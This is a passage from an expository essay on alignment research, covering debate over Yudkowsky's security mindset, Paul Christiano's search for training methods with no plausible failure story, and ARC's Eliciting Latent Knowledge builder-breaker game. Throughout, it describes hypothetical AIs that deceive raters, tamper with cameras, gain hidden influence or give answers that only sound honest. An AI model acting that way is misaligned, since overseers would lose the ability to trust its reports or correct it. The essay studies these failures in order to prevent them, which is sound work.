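John Maxwell, who had recently taken a computer security course, doubted that Yudkowsky had identified two separate skills. He thought they lay on a continuum, because the exam marks in his class had a single peak, whereas an ability that people either have or lack might have produced two. This is weak evidence, since an exam may test knowledge more than insight. Maxwell's stories from industry are stronger evidence. At one company, an engineer let attackers in by using the standard print function on a web page instead of the safe version, an error that a simple search of the code would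 have found. Maxwell believed that most organisations lack even ordinary paranoia, so plain diligence would prevent many security failures.

In the dialogue, Coral says that the distinction remains whether one calls it qualitative or quantitative. One commenter, who had discussed the second dialogue with Yudkowsky before publication, agreed that he had given little evidence that the deeper skill is often impossible to teach. Another described a medical equipment company that made one of its developers head of security and sent him to courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants and hire good people. This is a single anecdote, but it seems to conflict with Coral's claim to Amber that a company without the right person in charge from the start was doomed.

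The commenter niconiconi defended redundancy, which Coral treats as secondary. Secret sharing, a cryptographic technique, splits a key into parts held by different people, so a thief has to obtain most or all of them. Unlike Amber's seven keys on one disk, the parts have no common weakness. Several imperfect defences can together make a strong one if their failures are independent, but someone has to establish that they are.

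Maxwell evidently also wrote a long comment on the second dialogue, accusing Yudkowsky of making the problem look harder than it is. PayPal succeeded largely by fighting fraud, which its founders had not expected to face. Coral says the builders of a secure operating system must make every exposed part robust, along with everything those parts interact with. But Qubes, an operating system that keeps programs in separate compartments, avoids much of this work because its security depends mainly on the small piece of software that separates them. Maxwell thought hard problems often become easy when somebody finds the right framing. He added that Yudkowsky, whose employer depends on donations, has a financial interest in making AI safety seem difficult.

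Other commenters answered that Qubes supports Coral's view, since security experts led the project and made security its main aim from the start. They also noted that information can leak between the compartments, and that separation does not help if the flaw is in the program that handles the valuable data. Both sides have a point. As Yudkowsky recommends, the designers of Qubes removed an assumption, in this case that the whole operating system is free of bugs. But they also made the problem much smaller, which Coral gives Amber little reason to expect.

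The person who had discussed the dialogue with Yudkowsky saw no conflict here. In this person's view, researchers at MIRI routinely divided problems into trusted and untrusted parts and looked for ways around the difficulties. Yudkowsky had even named a likely way that alignment might turn out to be surprisingly easy, which was for researchers to find a good enough notion of corrigibility that was also easy to train into a system.

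## Christiano's search for algorithms with no plausible failure story

Yudkowsky outlined a safety story for a trained network but left its most important terms undefined. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, approaches the same problem by attacking his own proposals for training AI. He hopes to reach one for which nobody can find a plausible failure story.

### From logic to deep learning

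Christiano's early work with MIRI was in mathematical logic. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. It concerned Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1936, which says that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits Christiano with the original idea, which was to let the language describe its own probabilities instead. If the system gives a sentence φ a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that it does so:

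a < P(φ) < b implies P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A system with exact knowledge of its own probabilities would contradict itself on the sentence "you assign this sentence a probability below 30%". If it assigned 29%, it would be certain that the sentence was true, and if it assigned 30%, it would be certain that the sentence was false. The new system assigns 30% and is certain that this figure is within any distance of 30%, however small, but it cannot tell whether the figure is slightly above or below 30%.

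The researchers hoped this would help with the Löbian obstacle, but they had not shown that it did, and they had no way to compute the probabilities. Christiano had brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where the participants spent their time proving that one version after another would fail. A version that seemed to work emerged a day after the workshop was due to end. This process resembles his later method, though many mathematicians work this way.

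Christiano completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team working on aligning language models. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. He told Daniel Filan in an interview that December that he had spent years mostly writing code and now stared at whiteboards. In his *AMA* (2021), an online question session, he listed making reinforcement learning from human feedback more practical among his proudest achievements. This technique trains an AI to do what human judges rate highly, and it is also the first one he rejects using a failure story.

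### Earlier work on worst cases

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) deals with the worst case over inputs. A catastrophe is an event so bad that developers will not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. During training, developers can show an "oracle", perhaps a human inspector, any record of observations and actions, real or invented, and ask whether it is catastrophic, but there is no time to ask once the AI is acting in the world.

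If the developers could ask an unlimited number of questions, the problem would be easy. They would run the AI in every possible environment before each real episode, penalise any catastrophe they found, retrain and search again. This process must end for a competent learner, because each repetition teaches it something about avoiding catastrophes. The search makes the method impractical, because an environment that sends only 100 yes-or-no signals can do so in 2^100 ways, and checking a billion of them a second would take about 40 trillion years.

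Christiano suggested replacing the search with a second AI, an adversary rewarded for inventing situations where the first one fails. Once the adversary has lost a fixed number of games in a row, the first AI moves on to a real episode. He did not think this could work alone, since a better adversary might still find a failure, or one might occur in the real world. A commenter questioned the assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens. If the oracle judges only outcomes, an environment can produce a disaster no matter what the AI does, so the oracle has to judge the AI's decisions.

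By February 2018 Christiano had narrowed the aim to preventing "malign" failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to doing harm, and had set aside those caused by incompetence. He considered three techniques. The first was training against an adversary that searches for failures. If the adversary found the Nth type of failure after 2^N seconds, a year's search would find 24 types, and a thousand years would add only ten more. The second, verification, involves searching for a certificate that no input makes the system misbehave, but it needs a formal specification of misbehaviour that nobody knew how to write.

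The third technique was to look inside the system. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans might always cooperate in tests, but an alien who could read their thoughts might learn that they cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they had a chance to escape. He warned that developers who repeatedly train away the bad thoughts they recognise may be left with bad thoughts they can't detect. None of the three techniques seemed sufficient to him, but he saw no decisive objection to combining them.

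### The search procedure

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano looks for a training method that prevents egregious misalignment, his term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most techniques for preventing it depend on uncertain facts about what neural networks learn, so he considers the worst case, in which the method must work whatever model training happens to produce. The method must also be competitive, because he fears that developers who accept a slower or weaker AI for safety will lose out to those who don't.

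Christiano starts with an unsafe but useful training method as a benchmark and proposes a safer alternative. Then he looks for any story in which the alternative leads to egregious misalignment or is uncompetitive. If he can't find one, he specifies the algorithm in more detail, which makes failures easier to describe. If he does find one, he adds detail to the story to see whether it contradicts itself or anything known about the world. If the story still holds up, he goes back to designing the algorithm.

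When every algorithm looks doomed and he has no new ideas, Christiano examines the failure stories more closely. He may then add an explicit assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. His example is the "strategy stealing assumption", roughly that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy unaligned AI would use to gain influence.

The search can succeed in two ways. It may produce a precise algorithm with no known failure story, which researchers should then build and test. Or the failure stories may add up to a general account of why alignment is impossible without some further assumption, which would at least identify that assumption.

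One commenter recognised a technique from programming languages research. Let S(x, y) mean that proposal x is safe in world y. The researcher wants to establish

∃x ∀y S(x, y),

that is, that some proposal is safe in every plausible world. Checking every world for every proposal is hopeless, so the technique keeps a short list of the worlds that have defeated earlier proposals. It finds an x that is safe in all the worlds on the list, searches for a new y that defeats it, adds that y and repeats. When software does this for a program, a solver can sometimes establish that no counterexample remains. Christiano has only people who have looked for a counterexample and not found one.

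### Three proposals and the stories that defeated them

In the benchmark, an AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after any sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. In Christiano's failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan that gains influence in ways they cannot see, perhaps by changing some configuration files and sending an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. It then uses that influence to make the cameras show a fictional future more attractive than any real one.

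Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but he was far from certain. He still rejected human feedback because the story was consistent with everything he knew.

The obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters have missed. Christiano's version, iterated amplification, uses each generation of assistants to help people train a slightly more capable one. It relies on breaking hard questions into easier ones, which doesn't work for some kinds of knowledge. As he told Filan, nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by dividing the question into parts, because someone has to look.

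His failure story extends this to everything an AI learns in training. Training tests a vast number of possible models of the world against video and finds one that also predicts events off screen, such as what code a distant computer is running. That search is far too large for the assistants to repeat when answering a question, and they can't memorise its intermediate results. The developers could refuse to rely on the model, but they would lose economically valuable predictions. If they do rely on it, the AI may again choose a plan that hacks the cameras, and the assistants cannot reach the off-screen facts that are evidence of the hack.

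Imitative generalization was Christiano's response. Instead of searching for any network that predicts the data, training searches for something like a reference manual, which people could read and use to make the predictions themselves. A good manual must seem plausible to people and must help them predict well. If z is the manual and D the data, training looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + log P(D | z).

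The first term measures how plausible the manual is before anyone sees the data, and the second measures how well people predict the data using the manual.

To defeat this, Christiano imagined a manual that describes the world only in terms of atoms, with a short recipe for reading the video data off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. People using the manual could predict every frame without learning where the humans are. Adding a chapter on humans would lower the first term by making the manual longer. It would not change the second term, because the predictions were already perfect. Training would therefore leave the chapter out.

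This story turned out to be inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. Christiano then weakened the story. The AI has to use approximations, but it builds them from concepts that are simpler than human ones or alien to humans. The chapter on humans would still bring no benefit, and he thought this could probably happen.

A commenter asked why people wouldn't notice that the manual contained nothing they cared about and have the AI search again. Christiano's remarks to Filan suggest an answer. A system that models the world in terms of atoms can still talk fluently about cats, because it can predict when a person would say that a cat is present. Its answers would sound right, but they would be wrong whenever a human observer would be mistaken, and those are the cases in which people need its help.

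### Why a harder problem might be easier

A method that works in every plausible case is harder to find than one that works only in the likely cases, but Christiano gives three reasons why the search may be easier. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice, so researchers can try many ideas quickly. They can study simple, extreme cases, because a method that works in all cases must work in those too. And a method with no plausible failure story has a good chance of working on future AI whose design nobody can yet predict.

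One commenter accepted only the last of these. The commenter objected that a researcher presumably still has to understand a method's behaviour to show that it survives every failure story, and that a solution to toy cases may fail in practice. Christiano replied that existing algorithms still failed in toy cases, so researchers could work quickly for a long time before either problem arose. This is a good reason to start with toy cases, but it doesn't establish how much confidence an algorithm would deserve after passing them all.

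Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. In *AMA*, he put his odds of success at roughly even and called this estimate his biggest disagreement with the people around him, who wished him well but did not expect him to succeed. He had been much less hopeful ten years earlier. His optimism rests partly on his view that researchers in theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn clearly why they can't. He admits that alignment is much less precisely stated than those problems, and feasibility is one of his biggest concerns about the method. He told Filan that if the work was going nowhere, he would probably know by the end of 2022.

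Even if the search succeeded, Christiano did not "expect to literally have a proof-of-safety" (*My research methodology*). At best, he expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story. Experiments could still reveal failures that nobody had imagined. They would also be needed to measure quantities that theory leaves open, such as whether the safe method needs 1.01 or 101 times the resources of the unsafe one. He expected this practical work eventually to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude, and he gave about even odds that there would be no major theoretical insight.

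### What counts as plausible

The method depends on a judgement about which failure stories are plausible. If the test for plausibility is strict, a researcher might dismiss the story that would have exposed an unsafe algorithm, and so approve it. With a loose test, researchers could find a failure story for every algorithm.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the general approach, asked Christiano how he knew when a failure story was compelling enough to go back to designing algorithms. People had worried for years that amplification might fail at translation if the human helpers knew only one of the two languages. This seemed to Shah much like the objection about off-screen facts, so he wondered what had changed. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He had probably always had a failure story for amplification, but had at first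 hoped that modest changes would fix it.

Shah then described a general failure story. The designers of a training method fail to consider some circumstance C, and the AI learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C. Then C occurs. Since nobody can consider everything, Shah could not see why this story wouldn't rule out every algorithm.

Christiano said that he starts from stories like this, then asks what the rule is, what C is and why the combination leads the AI to kill people. He also asks why training would produce this model when another might score better or be easier to learn. These questions rule out some stories. For the rest, he would ideally keep going until he had specified the whole model, but a model may have billions of parameters, so after a limited number of questions he has to decide whether the story seems plausible enough. He agreed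 that this takes discretion. Shah concluded that he could not apply the method himself because he did not share the intuitions that guided Christiano's decisions.

This seriously limits the method, because two competent researchers who disagree about whether a failure story is plausible will also disagree about whether the algorithm has passed. Christiano's low bar for plausibility at least makes the safer error more likely. He would tend to waste research time by rejecting algorithms that would have worked, rather than accept ones that would fail.

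Accepting any plausible failure story may also rule out every algorithm. One commenter offered a story against every competitive scheme that relies on AI helpers. If no possible AI is both capable enough to help with alignment and simple enough for people to check without help, developers must at some point trust a helper they cannot check, and that helper may deceive them. The commenter compared this with evolution, which produced a first mammal too simple to help and humans too complicated to check, and apparently nothing in between that was both useful and safe. The story leaves out how the helper becomes deceptive, so Christiano could ask for more detail, as he did with Shah.

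Many readers also object that real networks don't learn anything as tidy as a simulation of atoms. Christiano agrees, but doubts that a method that fails on simple thinking will succeed on complicated thinking. People are more likely to understand some part of a larger, messier network, but less likely to understand every part, and safety may require understanding every part.

### Evidence on where the method came from

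The most direct comparison with Yudkowsky's standard came from a commenter who arranged five attitudes in order of strictness:

1. Naive alignment asks only for a story about how a scheme works.
2. Typical-case alignment asks that, after a hard search for failures, failure does not seem the likeliest outcome.
3. Worst-case alignment asks that the search turn up no plausible failure.
4. Ordinary paranoia asks that it turn up none that is even logically and physically possible.
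5. Security mindset also asks for a written safety story of the kind Yudkowsky proposed.

The commenter placed Christiano on the third step and MIRI, tentatively, on the fifth.

Christiano saw little difference between the third and fourth steps, since "plausible" is a matter of degree and a researcher can keep going until the remaining stories are absurd. He saw the fifth as a later stopping point for the same method. Researchers who had failed for a long time to find a failure story could ask why, and try to write an argument that no such story exists. The further they went in this direction, the more he expected experiments to replace theory.

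Christiano accepts that his method, carried far enough, leads towards the kind of argument Yudkowsky wants, but he looks to computer science for precedents.

Christiano first compares his method to the design of algorithms. A theorist who wants a fast algorithm for graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, may ask what happens if the graph consists of two dense clusters with only two lines between them. The theorist explains why the algorithm would fail on such a graph and then repairs the algorithm. Both the theorist and Christiano start with a vague hard case that they could make more precise. The theorist can list every point and line, but nobody can fully specify a story about the world. Christiano concedes that the theorist therefore has better-grounded intuitions about what counts as a hard case.

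The second precedent is early cryptography. Christiano suggests that before cryptographers had formal definitions, their method amounted to "Tell a story about how someone learns something about your secret". They gradually turned these stories into definitions such as semantic security, which requires that an encrypted message reveal nothing useful about its contents to anyone with realistic computing power. Researchers on interactive proofs likewise worked with loose notions of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them. He hopes that there is also a precise problem behind "plausible failure story".

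Another commenter was reminded of how Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing, described working on impossibility proofs with her colleagues. They alternated between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it, switching whenever they got stuck. Working only on impossibility was unwise because the task might be possible. Christiano's two ways of succeeding correspond closely to Lynch's two directions.

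He also differs from MIRI on how to choose problems. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand basic concepts such as optimisation and agency before trying to align anything. Christiano told Filan that he prefers to work on a concrete algorithm until it requires such a concept, because he doesn't know what he needs from the concept until then. He also said that competitiveness mattered much less to Yudkowsky than to him. He described MIRI's researchers as willing to take great pains and accept huge expense to have an AI perform one decisive task safely, while he wanted a safe counterpart to ordinary deep learning.

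On this evidence, the method owes more to theoretical computer science than to MIRI's proof programme. MIRI's influence is easier to see in the kind of disaster Christiano wants to prevent. When asked in *AMA* for the most important lesson of the past decade, he tentatively named the argument that training may produce a system that is "trying" to do something, and that such a system can perform well in training whatever its aim. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had already worried for years about capable systems with the wrong aims.

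### Objections from Dai and Yudkowsky

Wei Dai, who has a background in cryptography, drew the opposite lesson from Christiano's second precedent. Attackers have broken systems with security proofs, including those MIRI described in 2013, even though cryptographers have precise definitions, theorems and decades of practice. Dai asked why this record did not make Christiano much more pessimistic about alignment, where concepts are vaguer and experiments are harder.

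Christiano said he wasn't sure, and that he might become more pessimistic if he studied cases where experts' analyses had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, theorists could easily describe attacks that a security proof did not cover, and systems remained vulnerable mainly because people did not care enough to fix them. As a test, he proposed comparing a published security proof for SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers, with the software people actually run. He guessed that experts already knew of an important gap between the two, or that an interested outsider could find one with moderate effort. He also doubted the analogy to security, because alignment is more about not creating an adversary in the first place.

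If Christiano is right about SSH, failures of "provable security" are better evidence that people neglect known gaps than that they can't foresee them. This would support his claim that people can find failure stories when they try. It would be less reassuring about AI companies, which may neglect known gaps as software companies have. Before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, Christiano would want, as well as the argument on paper, proofs of whatever properties can be proved, tests on inputs chosen to cause trouble, and training runs made as unfavourable as the safety argument permits.

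Yudkowsky found it bizarre that Christiano's original post called egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that developers should be able to avoid whatever the empirical facts. He believed they both regarded such misalignment as the default result of optimising hard for almost anything. A newcomer might conclude that an AI would turn on people only if someone added unusual code, when nobody could yet write code that would reliably prevent it.

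Christiano changed the wording but defended the idea. Careless programming may well produce a file-unpacking program that can be tricked into recording everything the user types and sending it to a stranger, but we expect a correct program to avoid this whatever the facts about compression. An AI that searches for ingenious ways to kill its makers seemed to him a similar kind of mistake. He did not have this intuition about every failure. If someone asked for a bridge that would stand even in the worst case, he would wonder why that should be possible.

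He also denied that trying to build useful AI will turn out the way optimising for almost anything does. He had told Asya Bergal much the same two years earlier, in Bergal (2019), *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*. He said there was no good evidence for confident pessimism, and that people who were unworried then might well worry as human-level AI came closer. He guessed that new alignment techniques might remove 25–50% of the total risk, but his hopes for them accounted for only part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. The larger part was his belief that "winging it" would probably work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely.

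## The builder–breaker game for eliciting latent knowledge

One of Christiano's failure stories ended with an AI whose answers sound right but are wrong whenever a human observer would be mistaken. In December 2021 he, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Mark Xu of ARC published a long report on this difficulty, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). They asked how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts that its human judges cannot see, and called this problem ELK. They approached it through Christiano's search for algorithms with no plausible failure story, which they now wrote down as a game with two roles and a fixed order of moves.

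### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that uses sensors and machinery to guard a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera but do not know how to work the machinery, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. As in Christiano's earlier benchmark, the AI searches for actions whose forecast video people would rate highly.

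Some of the plans it considers will be too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, and another might feed the camera a false picture. People would approve of the video in either case. But the predictor would be unlikely to forecast that video correctly unless its calculations included the swap or the false picture. If people could ask whether the diamond was still in the room and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding the trick.

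The authors considered installing more sensors, so that a plan would have to fool all of them, but did not want to rely on this. A sophisticated enough plan might still succeed, and it seemed needlessly dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. In a follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano gave counterexamples to two related hopes. One was that an AI could help people design new sensors or experiments to expose the tampering. The other was that hidden tampering would resemble tampering people can see.

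### The direct translator and the human simulator

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts by adding a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train the reporter is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can be sure what happened, and to reward the reporter for matching people's answers. The hope is that it will keep answering honestly when the plans become too hard for people to follow.

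Looking for a fault in this requires a description of how the predictor and the people think. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that both use a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. A variable might be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as narrow as the voltage on one wire. The net gives the probability of each value of a variable, given the values of the variables whose arrows point to it. Once some values are known, one can calculate probabilities for the rest, which is called inference. The predictor enters the first part of the video and the planned actions, infers everything else and reads off the second part of the video. People have a different net. They enter both parts of the video and the actions, and infer what happened.

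The builder wants a reporter called the direct translator, which converts what the predictor has inferred into the variables that people use. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the points that the diamond occupies and looks up which of these locations they correspond to.

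A different reporter could ignore nearly everything the predictor has inferred. It would work out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions alone, and give that as its answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this reporter the human simulator. It is right whenever people would be right, so it correctly answers all the training questions, which are about cases that people understand.

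### The rules

A round of the game has five moves.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, meaning a way the world might be in which the strategy could fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail until a contradiction appears, or by showing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

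If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case, and play resumes at the second move. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, and play returns to the first move. In practice, the builder often gets to revise the desired reporter before giving up the strategy.

To win, the breaker has to show three things about the bad answer. First, the model must understand the question, which it does if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. Second, the answer must be clearly wrong. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly removed it, but replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years would be too unclear a case to use. Third, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The best sign of this is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while answering that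 the event did not happen.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know" and leave the final decision to human judgement. They argue that this has done no harm so far because every strategy they have examined fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew.

### One round in numbers

The builder proposes to train a reporter on, say, 10,000 cases that people have labelled correctly. The breaker uses the pair of Bayes nets as a test case. The builder hopes training will produce the direct translator, but the breaker points out that it could produce the human simulator instead. Both reporters match all 10,000 labels, so the training data give no reason to prefer either.

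Now suppose the people were fooled in 100 of the cases and labelled them wrongly. The direct translator gives the true answer in those cases, so it disagrees with 100 labels, an error rate of 1%. The human simulator makes the same mistakes as the people and still matches every label. Training that rewards agreement with the labels now favours the simulator.

Later, a stronger AI considers 1,000 new plans, 50 of which involve tampering that no person could detect from the video. The direct translator reports all 50, while the human simulator reports none. If the simulator is right about the other 950, its accuracy is 95%, but even one undetected plan is enough to cause a failure if the AI picks it. The AI looks for the plan with the most attractive video, and a false picture of a perfectly safe diamond may beat the video of any real defence.

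Wrong labels matter a great deal, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets them aside for most of its length. It estimates that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, training can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, and it suggests several ways to achieve that rate. Developers could penalise only those answers that people are confident are wrong. They could also train an AI to point out how a human judgement might be mistaken, or recheck the few examples that influence the reporter most. These methods don't address what the report considers the deeper problem, which is that both reporters fit the data equally well even when the labels are perfect.

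### Why the builder cannot plead realism

A real neural network is unlikely to consist of one tidy Bayes net, and the authors agree that a trained predictor would be much messier. They don't let the builder use this as a defence. A predictor that was a tidy Bayes net would be neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so a worst-case strategy has to work for it, however unlikely it is. They also share Christiano's earlier doubt that messiness would make the problem easier, since a messy predictor would probably use something like this inference alongside other methods.

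A commenter on *ARC's first technical report*, the post in which the Alignment Research Center announced the work, sharpened the objection, arguing that if real minds are messier than Bayes nets, then Bayes nets can't be the worst case, and a strategy that works for them may fail in reality. Cotra answered that the Bayes net was only the breaker's first choice, and that if the builder finds a strategy that handles it, the breaker can respond with something more complicated. She added that Christiano and Xu have other simple cases, such as a predictor that makes deductions from a set of axioms, and that much the same counterexamples seem to apply to all of them.

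The rule is slightly less strict than it sounds. In the fifth move, the builder can argue that a scenario is implausible without showing that it is impossible. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also excludes a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022 and then says "banana", on the expectation that ordinary training techniques would rule it out. So the breaker needs a simple and coherent case, which can be very improbable, and a bad reporter that there is some reason to think training would produce.

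### Three ways to get better data

The human simulator survives training because every label records what a person concluded from the video. In the next three strategies, the builder tries to collect labels that a simulated person would get wrong.

In the first, a trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the case. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who looks for signs of 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer will get this case wrong, but the direct translator will get it right.

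The breaker answers with a better simulator, which still reasons with the human Bayes net but far more thoroughly, like an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the two are tied again. The simulator and the translator differ once the AI finds an attack that depends on something missing from the human net. The authors' example is an obscure fact about transistors that lets a harmless-looking sequence of operations corrupt the computer's memory.

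The builder's second strategy is to teach people what they don't know. AI assistants run experiments, examine arguments and explain the results, which the authors loosely call "doing science". These assistants might deceive people, but the authors assume for the sake of argument that techniques such as iterated amplification prevent this. People then label the cases using everything they have learned.

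The breaker argues that training by gradient descent and learning by explanation are different processes, so there is no reason to expect them to yield the same knowledge for the same amount of computing. For example, a version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take much more computing to train. ELK has to be competitive, so the assistants' computing is limited. The bad reporter simulates a person who knows everything the assistants could teach within that limit, and it fails when the AI uses knowledge beyond it. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that a builder could defeat this counterexample by showing that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but it does not offer a way to show this.

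The third strategy uses imitative generalization, with a Bayes net in place of the reference manual. People would adopt the best net that gradient descent could find and use it to label the cases. The builder hopes that this net will add knowledge about transistors and leave the variables "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. The breaker replies, much as Christiano did with the manual about atoms, that the best net may contain no such variables, in which case people who adopted it could not say where the diamond was.

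The authors call the remaining task ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things a mind uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in an unfamiliar model, and the difficulty is finding how that model corresponds to the human one. The authors did not think it was hopeless. They suggest that if aliens simulating our universe gave us their code, we might need only a few years to recognise ourselves in it, although discovering the code unaided could have taken tens of thousands of years. They wanted to describe how people would know they had found the right correspondence, but could not. They were also unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK. Much of the rest might involve predictors that learn new models or search for plans while they run.

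### Five penalties

Since better data did not separate the two reporters, the builder turned to how they work inside. Training would now minimise

E + λR,

where E is the reporter's error on the questions, R is a penalty for some feature of its internal workings, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, E is zero for both, and training should favour whichever has the smaller R.

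**Complexity.** The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor, which might be much shorter. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger, which may lengthen the translation rules but doesn't change the size of the human model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the simulator always takes 1,000,000 units to describe and the translator takes one unit for every 100 variables in the predictor.

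| Variables in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | translator |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | tie |
| 10 billion | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | simulator |

A larger λ does not help, because it multiplies both columns equally. Beyond the tie, it only pushes training harder towards the simulator.

The authors give a more concrete example using the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They imagine people in that world who see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. These people think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally, while the predictor tracks every cell. To find an object, the translator must store the object's exact pattern of cells, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern.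 The simulator stores only how people expect the object to behave, and the authors assume that its length grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the translator is therefore more complex than the simulator.

**Computation time.** The builder can propose penalizing computation time, because the simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator might almost look the answer up. The breaker can again reply that a predictor with 10^13 variables may take a long time to search. But this reply is weaker here. The simulator has to make the best inferences it can, and some are extremely hard, such as working out what an encrypted message says. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. The breaker therefore has to assume that the training questions never require the simulator to do very hard inference, or that the hard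 ones are too hard for the translator as well. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* expresses much more hope of overcoming this counterexample than the earlier ones, and does not rule out a cleverly chosen set of questions on which answering honestly would be faster.

**Downstream variables.** The builder penalises the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, as well as for its own computation. This should favour the translator over the simulator, because the predictor works out events before it works out the video that will show them. The translator needs only the events, but the simulator seems to need the video. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips after the robber has gone. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, but the simulator also needs the predictor to work out whether the screen will rip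 and reveal the theft.

The breaker describes a robber who first arranges for the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and who will steal the diamond only if the arrangement works. At that point nobody can tell whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is already certain that people will believe it is safe. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. Training may produce a reporter that takes this shortcut if the shortcut ever helps during training. That reporter would give the wrong answer in the case that matters, when the diamond is gone but people believe it is safe.

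A translator works with only one predictor. For example, it might decide whether a diamond is present by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a test that would be meaningless for any other predictor. But the human simulator works with every predictor that represents video in the same way, so the builder penalises a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

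The breaker's bad reporter contains a description of the right predictor and makes a few spot checks against it. If the checks fail, it gives nonsense answers, and if they pass, it behaves as a human simulator, so it works with only one predictor. This adds little complexity to the reporter if the predictor has a short description. Even an enormous predictor could have one, just as a few physical laws govern a vast number of atoms. However, the authors noted that the predictor must also contain a good deal of information about how the world starts out, including the people in it, and that this information is not simple. They doubted that this would rescue the proposal but did not consider the question settled.

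**Inconsistency.** The last penalty compares a reporter's answers across many cases. In the paper's example, the vault's AI stops the robber in 1% of cases, and in another 1% it tampers with the sensors so that the diamond only looks safe. Some plans have a feature X, perhaps repeatedly reading one location in memory, which is really a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% when X is present. People can see X but don't think it matters, so they leave the chance at 1%.

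When X is present, the diamond looks safe about half the time. People consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the human simulator divides these cases evenly between them. It reports each in 25% of all cases with X, but both together in only 0.5%, compared with about 6% if the two were unrelated. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1% and both in about 0.5%, as expected if the two were unrelated. Checking for a negative correlation would therefore detect the human simulator.

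A bad reporter might learn to pass the consistency check by starting with the simulator's answers, finding the pairs that would look suspicious and adjusting them. To adjust them in the right direction, it has to discover where people's expectations are mistaken, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. The breaker suggests using a smaller model instead. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10^12 × N, a model of size 2N might reveal many of the same mistakes with a tiny fraction of the computation. The authors called their argument "very far from watertight" and thought some consistency check might well give honesty a large advantage.

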